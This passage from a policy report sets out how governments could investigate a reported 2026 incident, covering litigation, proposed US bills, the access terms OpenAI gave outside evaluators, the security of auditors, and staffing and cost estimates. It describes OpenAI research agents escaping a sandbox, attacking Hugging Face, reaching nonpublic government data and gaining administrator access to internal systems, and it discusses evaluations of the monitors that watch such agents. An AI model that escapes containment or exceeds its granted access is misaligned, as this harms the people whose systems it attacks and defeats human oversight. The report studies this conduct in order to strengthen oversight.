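The per-violation penalties are unlikely to be the main pressure on OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of consumers misled. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that the state is also asking for court-ordered changes and any profits OpenAI gained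 through the alleged misconduct. Either could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

**Congress.** In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called for Congress to obtain all the incident reports and technical findings. It singled out the week between Hugging Face repelling the intruders and OpenAI noticing the activity on its own systems. This was a good choice, because the dates OpenAI set for METR and Redwood left that week out.

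Axios reported in September that Hawley had opened an inquiry. At a hearing on 30 September he focused on remedies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and outlined a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. He may well be right about liability, but passing the bill would not establish what happened in July. The inquiry may also run out of time, because Democrats won majorities in the November elections and Hawley, a Republican, will lose any committee chairmanship in January, along with its influence over subpoenas.

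Some governments already hold part of the evidence because their own systems were involved. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and said the agents had reached only public information. Both agencies can check that claim against their own logs without a subpoena.

Australia would have a harder time obtaining evidence. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June. An Australian parliamentary hearing can question the affected agencies and any company staff in the country, but it would struggle to compel executives in San Francisco to testify or hand over server records. Australia would have to rely on OpenAI to provide the remaining evidence voluntarily or on US authorities to help obtain it.

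### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Neither has become law. If they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a tiered system in which a developer's duties depend on its size. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require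 independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI supports the bill.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, this official would receive incident reports and license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that would continuously assess the largest developers. They would judge whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, which is a different task from establishing how a particular incident happened. The Under Secretary could probably find investigators among them, but would need clear authority to send them in.

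The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the state definition it follows. In the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan, theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if it did not result in death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would then probably have been reportable, unless OpenAI could show that agents breaking out of its sandbox was not a loss of control. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to report incidents or undergo audits. States would keep their consumer protection powers, which California used to sue OpenAI.

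**The AI Kill Switch Act** would mainly create an emergency power. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents. A developer under such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operational records, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Officials could then check compliance through audits, on-site inspections or forensic reviews.

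These powers would be valuable to a fact-finder, but the inspections would be meant to check whether the company had obeyed the order. A legislature that wants them to establish causes should say so. The bill's coverage is also a problem, because it includes only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. HPIM had no outside users and no revenue, so the bill might not have covered the main model in the incident that increased support for it.

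Critics object to the bill on other grounds. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill to stop such intrusions quickly. He also expected companies to settle for the legal minimum on safety. The first objection seems right about the July attack on Hugging Face, which was over before any official knew that an OpenAI model was involved. It is much less persuasive against orders to preserve records, which help even when they are issued late.

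Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to a duty to cooperate with investigators. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that it would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. The framework is still only a proposal, but this provision may have better prospects than it did in October because Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could chair it in the new Congress.

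### Building an investigation from existing powers

A government that faces an incident before any of these bills passes can combine existing bodies. In California, the Attorney General could subpoena records and hire outside specialists to analyse them. The state should keep that team separate from the lawyers preparing a case, and decide early what employees can say without risk.

In the EU, the Commission could use Article 91 to demand records and Article 92 to appoint experts. It should have those experts under contract before it needs them. UK AISI and CAISI could add a clause to their voluntary agreements in which developers promise to preserve records, keep a working copy of the model and admit investigators after a serious incident. Developers might accept this because they want good relations with both institutes. The clause would be much harder to negotiate in the week after an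 attack.

The US president could also recreate something like the CSRB by executive order within days. Such a board would be useful when a company cooperates, but if the company doesn't, Congress would have to provide the subpoena power and legal right of access that the NTSB has. The best long-term arrangement is probably a small permanent staff with those powers that can bring in outside specialists and company engineers and direct their work. AI incidents do not yet justify an organisation as large as the NTSB, and a new board might do better starting inside an established safety agency, provided that agency could not edit the board's reports or choose its cases.

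## Setting the questions and getting access to unreleased models, records and staff

Even an investigator with legal powers should settle the questions first, because they determine which records, systems and people to ask for. An inquiry that starts from whatever the developer offers will tend to cover only the questions that material can answer.

### The questions to answer

Arnold and Llerena set out three groups of questions about the July incident.

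The questions begin with how serious the behaviour was, which depends on the strength of the sandbox, the pressure that the prompts and incentives created, and the effort needed to stop the agents. It also depends on whether the models were "helpful-only", meaning that their developer had trained them to follow even dangerous instructions. The answers help show whether something similar is likely outside a test. It is worrying if an agent leaves a weak sandbox while working on an impossible task, and much more worrying if it leaves a strong one with little provocation.

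They then ask how well prepared the company was, including whether its own monitoring flagged the incident. The agreement with METR and Redwood covered almost none of this.

The remaining questions are about current security: whether harm is continuing, what is still unknown about the models, and what new safeguards the developer will add before running them again. These questions are the most urgent because the developer may restart its tests before the investigators publish anything, but an inquiry into past events can easily neglect them.

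METR's proposal of July 2026, as The Decoder described it, concentrates on the model. Investigators would first establish the nature of the misbehaviour, including which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would then look for its root cause in training and deployment. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. METR wants to know whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

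A government should use both lists, because METR's has little on what managers knew and decided, and Arnold and Llerena's has little on training. Some questions are more urgent than others. Investigators should find out within days whether harm is continuing and when the developer intends to restart. Establishing the order of events and the warning signs might take several weeks, and determining the effect of training could take months.

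### What access each question needs

The table below matches the main questions to the evidence that could answer them. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saved partway through training.

| Question | Access needed | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is any harm continuing? | Current network and login records from the developer and the victims | Whether an agent or a stolen credential still has access somewhere |
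| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Complete transcripts, and a separate record to check them against | Whether missing transcripts would change the account |
| How hard was the sandbox to escape? | Configuration records, code and a working copy of the test environment | Whether the escape took unusual skill or used an opening that staff had left |
| What pushed the agents towards it? | Prompts, task files, scoring code, and the ability to rerun the test with one condition changed | Whether the tasks, the scoring or the model's own tendencies mattered most |
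| Would the model do this elsewhere, or do something worse? | The ability to run the model and read its reasoning | How far the findings apply beyond this one test |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Training data, records of what training rewarded, and checkpoints | When the behaviour first appeared, and whether it might return in the next model |
| Did monitoring work? | Monitoring code, alerts, and records of who opened them | Whether the system missed the activity or a person dismissed the alert |
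| What did staff and managers know? | Internal messages, on-call records and interviews | Whether people misunderstood the danger, failed to pass it on, or decided to continue |
| Will the repairs work? | The repaired systems, and a return visit some months later | Whether the company's plan has changed anything |

One kind of evidence often can't replace another. The records show that OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, but investigators would have to ask the staff what they thought was happening. Investigators would also need the transcripts of 1,200 agents, which nobody's memory could replace.

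OpenAI encrypted HPIM, its research model, so nobody can run it. Two rows of the table therefore have no good answers: what pushed the agents towards the attack, and whether the model would do the same or worse elsewhere.

Investigators could still learn a good deal about the cause. METR proposes searching the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred during training, and this doesn't require running HPIM. Checkpoints from the same training run might show when the behaviour emerged, if OpenAI kept them and allowed their use. GPT-5.6 Sol is a weaker substitute because a different model may behave differently in the same situation.

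An encrypted model still exists, so a government could ask who holds the key and under what conditions OpenAI would allow a supervised rerun. There is a precedent for such access in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the four participating developers each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. HPIM is a harder case because it had already attacked someone, but that also makes a controlled rerun more valuable.

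Even with access to the model, investigators would need many runs. If they gave 100 agents solvable exercises and none tried to break out, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 36 out of 1,200 agents. (When nothing happens, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of runs.) The July agents also influenced one another through their message board, so some reruns would have to involve whole groups, and each group would count as roughly one observation.

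### Assurance levels

Investigators rarely get everything in the table, so they need a way to tell readers how far to trust their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can conclude given how much it has seen and how much it has had to take on trust.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.

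**AAL-2** requires the auditor to use more nonpublic information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor also examines risks across the company, so it can comment on the organisation's behaviour as well as a single model's. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume progressively less and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

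Auditors should get more access at higher levels. The paper lists model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. An incident investigator should ask for the computing records early, because they could independently show what ran and when.

The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its transcripts gave it much more evidence than most audits have, but the company's conduct was outside its scope, so it lacked the organisation-wide view that AAL-2 requires. A single grade would also have hidden how much the support for its findings varied. For fact-finding, stating the support for each important finding is more useful than grading the whole report.

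Government investigators will often want AAL-4 confidence, since a company under investigation has more reason than usual to mislead, but they can't get it yet. Statements under oath, with penalties for lying, can partly make up for this, and a voluntary audit doesn't have them.

### The access that OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI's agreements from July and November 2026 show what a leading developer will accept voluntarily. On 12 September that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer for weeks or months. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

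The July exercise was separate from the Hugging Face inquiry, although it began on the day OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers described having "a deep level of access", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

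On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for understanding AI behaviour, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Agreement | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts on site; OpenAI devices that never left the premises; a 61-page report for OpenAI but only a broad summary for the public; no right to disclose redactions independently |
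| Apollo, four months, six people | Check whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Relevant code and training data, records of training rewards and reasoning, and checkpoints it can query | Only agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR, November | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
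| Transluce, six weeks from early December | Review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts | OpenAI approves the assessors and any further access; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

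*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, described much of Apollo's access. The METR terms come from OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

These terms give assessors less access than employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. She also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's October standard was access to code and infrastructure comparable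 to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasted the November terms with that standard. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own documents support the criticism on this point.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It can also reasonably argue that a specialist studying one training run doesn't need the whole company's messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than most outside evaluators have had.

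The terms would be a poor model for an incident investigation, even if they suit the research. An agreement like Transluce's would have stopped investigators of the July attack from publishing any results about HPIM. Access limited to agreed periods, like Apollo's, could have excluded the spring warning signs, as the dates OpenAI set for METR and Redwood did. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

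Some of the November terms are better than the July ones. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, information that the July pilot's summary lacks.

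The rule about unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing document may also contain trade secrets. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee may well be fair, but a government inquiry should send such disputes to someone with no position at the company, such as a retired judge with technical advisers.

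### Why developers limit access, and what would reassure them

Details of how a company trains its models are very valuable to competitors, and Reuters reported that companies fear evaluators' staff could take those details to rivals. The fear is plausible, since a single evaluator, METR, received nonpublic information from four competing developers for its risk report.

Security is also a good reason for caution. The July transcripts contain working attack methods, and investigators may need to run models with some safeguards removed. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of recent tests at two outside testing partners. The Anthropic intrusions disclosed in July also involved a third party's test environment. Sending a copy of a model like HPIM to an investigator's office would add another place from which it could escape or be stolen.

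**Attacks on METR.** Auditors are targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems.

In March, an intruder stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account. A researcher had put the key on a personal server that a faulty application left open to the internet. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of computing credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models heavily, and nobody had set a spending limit on the key.

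In May, METR received a tip that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route to unpublished test data, and someone had mistakenly stored some sensitive model output there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR and its consultants concluded that the attackers had not reached any nonpublic data.

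METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods and companies' internal incidents. Internal barriers keep most of its researchers from accessing the two most sensitive categories. The March intruder stole a researcher's key but got no sensitive data, largely because that researcher had no access to it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated public systems from internal ones and expanded monitoring.

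These near-misses, as METR itself called them, support developers' insistence on keeping the most sensitive evidence on their own premises, but they don't justify withholding it from investigators altogether. The developers' records haven't been safe either, since OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to its internal systems.

Several arrangements can protect secrets, but each has a cost for the investigation.

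| Safeguard | What it protects against | Problem for investigators, and a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Company devices that stay on site | Copying and theft | The company could see what investigators search for; let only a separate security team read the device logs |
| Escorts | Access to unrelated areas or material | Staff may not speak freely; keep escorts out of interviews |
| Vetting of investigators | Leaks and conflicts of interest | The company could exclude critics; require a specific objection in writing |
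| A secure room for a few members of the team | Exposure of the most valuable secrets | Colleagues can't check the work; let at least two people see everything important |
| AI-generated summaries of material too sensitive to share | Direct disclosure | A summary may omit the crucial detail; compare a random sample with the originals |

Brundage and colleagues propose the last two, and the July pilot used the first two. Summaries deserve the most suspicion. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, said the output of its analysis agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Those investigators could at least go back to the transcripts. If a developer's own model writes the summary and investigators can't see the source, they have little protection against omissions.

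Investigators may also need to hide their test prompts from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage leads, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind's staff thought this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government could then test a model without revealing which weaknesses worried it. The technique wouldn't help with emails, code or interviews.

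Most of these concerns justify limits on copying, removing or publishing information, but they are much weaker reasons to limit which questions investigators ask or which weeks they study. Letting an auditor read June's records but not May's does not make a trade secret any safer if the auditor would read both in the same secure room. When a developer asks for a narrower scope on security grounds, the government should first ask whether stricter handling rules would solve the problem.

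Access to internal messages is harder to arrange because they contain personal matters, legal advice and unrelated business. Most inquiries probably don't need full access to Slack. Investigators could choose the channels, dates and search terms, and a separate reviewer could remove legally protected messages before anyone on the inquiry reads them. The company should not run the search alone, given how much OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed.

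### Interviewing staff

Employees can point investigators to records that the investigators didn't know existed. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". In July, employees might have led investigators straight to the Artifactory message board that one OpenAI team had seen in late May.

Apollo's terms show how a company can control those conversations. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. These terms may be enough for research on training, but an employee with a complaint about a manager would have to let the company know they were talking to Apollo.

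Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, and a good investigator would look for corroboration anyway, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of what a manager said in a meeting. An inquiry should be able to publish such accounts, labelled as testimony, alongside the company's response.

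Investigators should choose the interviewees themselves, starting from on-call schedules and the message records. They should speak to junior staff before managers, and to each person separately, so that the first account doesn't shape the others. Employees who want a lawyer shouldn't use the company's, whose duty is to the company. Former employees are also worth contacting because they have less to lose, although some may have grievances.

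### Protection for employees who speak

By November 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz relays that they were dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. If that is accurate, OpenAI was enforcing confidentiality, and a developer does need to control who shares its secrets with outsiders. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

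All three researchers have criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, saying the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

Balesni's criticism of the access terms doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed anyone in retaliation. OpenAI's stated reason isn't enough to establish misconduct, which depends on what the researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. A government investigator could examine those facts, and should if the dismissals affected the evidence. Either way, other employees have seen colleagues who helped an outside inquiry lose their jobs over information sharing, and some will be more careful about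 what they say.

The formal protections mostly cover reports to government. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and its policy recognises their right to disclose information to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so an employee can't assume that either protection covers a conversation with them. AIWI, which presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer. Its undated assessment also found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

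A government that appoints an auditor can reduce this uncertainty. Its order should say that the auditor receives information on the agency's behalf, and the developer should tell all staff in writing that confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from answering the auditor's questions. Staff also need a way to contact investigators without using company devices. These measures won't protect someone who leaks unrelated secrets to a competitor, so the notice should state clearly what it covers.

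### A checklist for the terms of reference

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols on scope, secure working, disputes, employee discussions, attestation, conflicts of interest and publication. A government's terms of reference need to cover most of the same topics, but different parties would make the decisions.

1. **Questions.** Include the company's conduct as well as the agents'. The company may comment on the questions but not remove any. Investigators may add more as evidence emerges.
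2. **Dates.** Start from the earliest known warning sign, and let investigators extend the period in either direction.
3. **Models and organisations.** Name every model involved, whether or not the developer meant to release it. Include testing partners and suppliers.
4. **Preservation.** List the transcripts, server copies, models and checkpoints that the company must keep. For anything encrypted, name the person who holds the key.
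5. **Records.** Let investigators run their own searches. Where the company supplies a selection, require it to disclose how it searched and to provide a separate list of what ran and when.
6. **Running the model.** Agree on the place, the number of runs, who may watch, and access to the model's reasoning. Remove any filter that would prevent investigators from analysing an attack.
7. **Training.** Provide the relevant data, the record of what training rewarded, and a way to search both.
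8. **Internal messages.** Fix the channels, dates and search terms, and appoint someone outside the company to remove protected material.
9. **Interviews.** Investigators choose whom to see, including former staff, and no manager or escort attends.
10. **Protection for witnesses.** Ban retaliation for cooperating, waive confidentiality agreements for the purposes of the inquiry, and provide a private channel.
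11. **Handling of secrets.** Specify devices, secure rooms, vetting and the investigators' own security, with prompt notice to the developer if someone attacks them.
12. **Refusals.** Require a written reason within two working days. Someone outside the company decides disputes, and investigators may publish the fact of any refusal.
13. **Attestations.** A named senior person signs each statement that investigators can't check, and corrects it if it proves wrong.
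14. **Publication.** Allow findings about unreleased models, and require the report to say where missing evidence limits a conclusion.
15. **Timetable.** Set a date for a first factual statement, a date for the full report, and a return visit to check the repairs.

If time for negotiation is short, items 1, 2 and 5 deserve the most effort. An investigator can often work around a missing interview or a slow reply, but won't know what to look for in a period or set of records that the terms exclude.

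## Staff, skills and cost

Access to records, models and staff is little use to a government if nobody there can interpret what it learns from them. Few people have the skills, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Even so, salaries may not be the largest expense. In the July inquiry at OpenAI, computing probably cost several times as much as the investigators' time.

### The skills an investigation needs

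| Skill | Work in an investigation | Where it should sit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Explaining agents' behaviour, reading training records, designing reruns | A few people in government; contractors can do most of the work |
| Digital forensics | Tracing an intrusion through logs and copied servers | Contractors, with a government specialist to check them |
| Security engineering | Testing how hard a sandbox was to escape; protecting the evidence | Contractors for the tests; government for its own security |
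| Data engineering | Rebuilding fragmented records, finding gaps, running large searches | At least one person in government, more under contract |
| Interviewing | Questioning staff and managers | Government |
| Law | Drafting orders, protecting witnesses, handling claims of privilege | Government |
| Report writing | Turning the evidence into findings that outsiders can follow | Government editor; specialists draft the technical parts |

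Forensics is the easiest of these to buy, because many firms already investigate intrusions. Interviewing and legal work should stay inside government because they use its legal powers. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Few machine-learning researchers have questioned a reluctant witness, so the Commission would do better to borrow interviewers who work on its competition cases.

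A government could contract out all the machine-learning work, but it would struggle to ask the right questions or judge the answers. For example, an official with no technical background might have accepted OpenAI's first batches of transcripts as a generous disclosure, without thinking to check whether they were complete. The government also needs someone who can open the same data as its auditor, repeat part of the analysis and notice if an AI tool has made something up.

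Stein and colleagues found that in other industries, public bodies that examine complex products themselves mostly employ technical specialists as auditors. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70% of auditors are specialists. Bodies that only supervise private auditors can rely more on generalists. Relying on generalists works when everyone agrees on how to do an audit, but AI incident investigation has no settled method yet, so even a government that contracts out most of the work will need its own technical staff.

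An investigation also needs a coordinator. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* to turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan with clear deliverables. A coordinator could have helped the July investigators, who had a dozen large searches to run.

### What the agencies have now

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Pay |
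|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No published figure | $10 million to $11 million; $28 million request for fiscal 2027 | Standard federal scale ends at $195,200 in Washington (2025), with exceptions for senior scientists |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million (about $89 million) | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom 71 work in the two enforcement units | Part of the Commission's budget | Commission scales; many new posts are contract positions |
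| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | No published figure | No published figure | State scales |
| NTSB, for comparison | About 400 | $140 million in fiscal 2024 | Federal scales |

Estimates of CAISI's budget depend on what they include. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave a base of $11.0 million for CAISI, whose parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, put the allocation at $10 million. IFP, a think tank, counted about $15 million by including a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, but the renaming did not bring more money.

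Britain spends about eight times as much. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and the UK science department's annual report repeats the staff figure. IFP calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. Share of government spending is a poor measure of need, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the government's size.

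UK AISI exceeds civil service pay limits by adding a technical allowance. At the highest advertised level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The US has a less generous equivalent in special categories for senior scientists, which IFP recommends for team leaders. Other governments could copy either method without reforming their whole pay system.

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that just over 40 of the office's 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission lists administrators, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the rest. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two enforcement units expect about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring them to roughly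 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

None of the three state offices appears to have published how many people handle AI incident reports. These offices are part of agencies with many other duties, so the number could be very small. A legislature that wants to know whether its reporting law works should ask for this figure first.

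The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles more than a thousand accidents a year, many involving small private aircraft. This caseload is enough to keep specialists in engines or crew performance busy. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, so an AI investigator will need other work between cases. Testing models for a government institute would keep the same skills current.

### The estimate that large jurisdictions need hundreds of auditors

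In a 2024 comparison of nine industries, Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They counted the auditing staff at US public bodies in several of those industries, then scaled each number to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Regime | Actual auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
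| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft certification | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Securities, telecoms devices, company accounts | 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 in each |

The paper argues that advanced AI most resembles the regimes with high risks and few companies, which mostly have scaled figures in the hundreds. It fairly calls the result a rough first approximation. The nuclear figure multiplies 40 real people by more than thirty, so a small change in how one measures that industry would shift the figure by hundreds. The method also ties staffing to revenue, so if AI revenue doubled, the estimate would double even if the same few companies were training the same number of models.

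The estimate does not apply well to incident work, because routine audits grow with the number of products and companies, while an investigation unit's workload depends on how many serious events occur and how hard they are to explain. A more useful assumption in the paper is that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors in the most demanding cases. A government expecting two large investigations to overlap might therefore want access to about 24 people, many of whom could be contractors.

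An entire system of licensing, testing and audit could plausibly need hundreds of staff, but a legislature shouldn't wait until it can afford that many before setting up a unit to investigate incidents.

### What the July inquiry cost

Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 of computing credit. Three people spent six days at OpenAI (18 investigator-days), so the computing cost about $22,000 per investigator-day on site.

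IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Over 220 working days, that is roughly $1,600 a day. By this measure, the computing cost about 14 times as much as the people using it.

The ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out the investigators' work away from OpenAI's offices. If all three had worked full time from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August, their time would have cost about $95,000 at the same rate. Computing would still have been about 80% of the total cost.

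The analysis was so expensive because the team ran the same very long transcripts through the models many times, searching all of them again for each new question. When OpenAI supplied better data, the team had to redo some of the work. They couldn't repeat every earlier experiment on the full collection, so parts of the report rely on the smaller one. A larger budget alone would not have fixed this, because the team also needed more time.

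The July figure is about $300 per transcript. At that price, closely reading the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search would have cost nearly $3 billion. Most transcripts are probably far shorter than those from July, but investigators still can't read every one that closely. They need a cheap first filter, a way to measure what it misses, and a careful reading of the transcripts it selects.

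IFP's budget for CAISI sets computing costs at only 8% of staff and overhead costs. That may be reasonable for an agency that mostly designs and runs standard tests, but an investigation unit with the same ratio would use up its computing budget during its first large case.

### An illustrative budget for a standing team

The illustrative example below assumes four major incidents a year and 16 permanent staff: five machine-learning researchers, three forensics and security specialists, two data engineers, two interviewers, two lawyers, an editor and a head. Each inquiry also uses six contractors for 60 days at $2,500 a day.

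| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 16 people at $350,000, including overheads | $5.6 million |
| Contract specialists | $0.9 million per incident | $3.6 million |
| Computing to read the evidence | $2 million per incident | $8.0 million |
| Computing to rerun models | $0.5 million per incident | $2.0 million |
| Secure rooms, travel, outside legal advice, retainers | Fixed | $2.0 million |
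| **Total** | | **$21.2 million** |

The $2 million for reading is five times the July figure. The multiplier is a guess, but the July figure alone would be too low. A government inquiry would cover a longer period, search staff messages and training records as well as transcripts, and have a second model check the first. The July agreement left out most of this.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following totals.

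| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, per incident | $0.4 million: total $14.8 million | $6 million: total $37.2 million |
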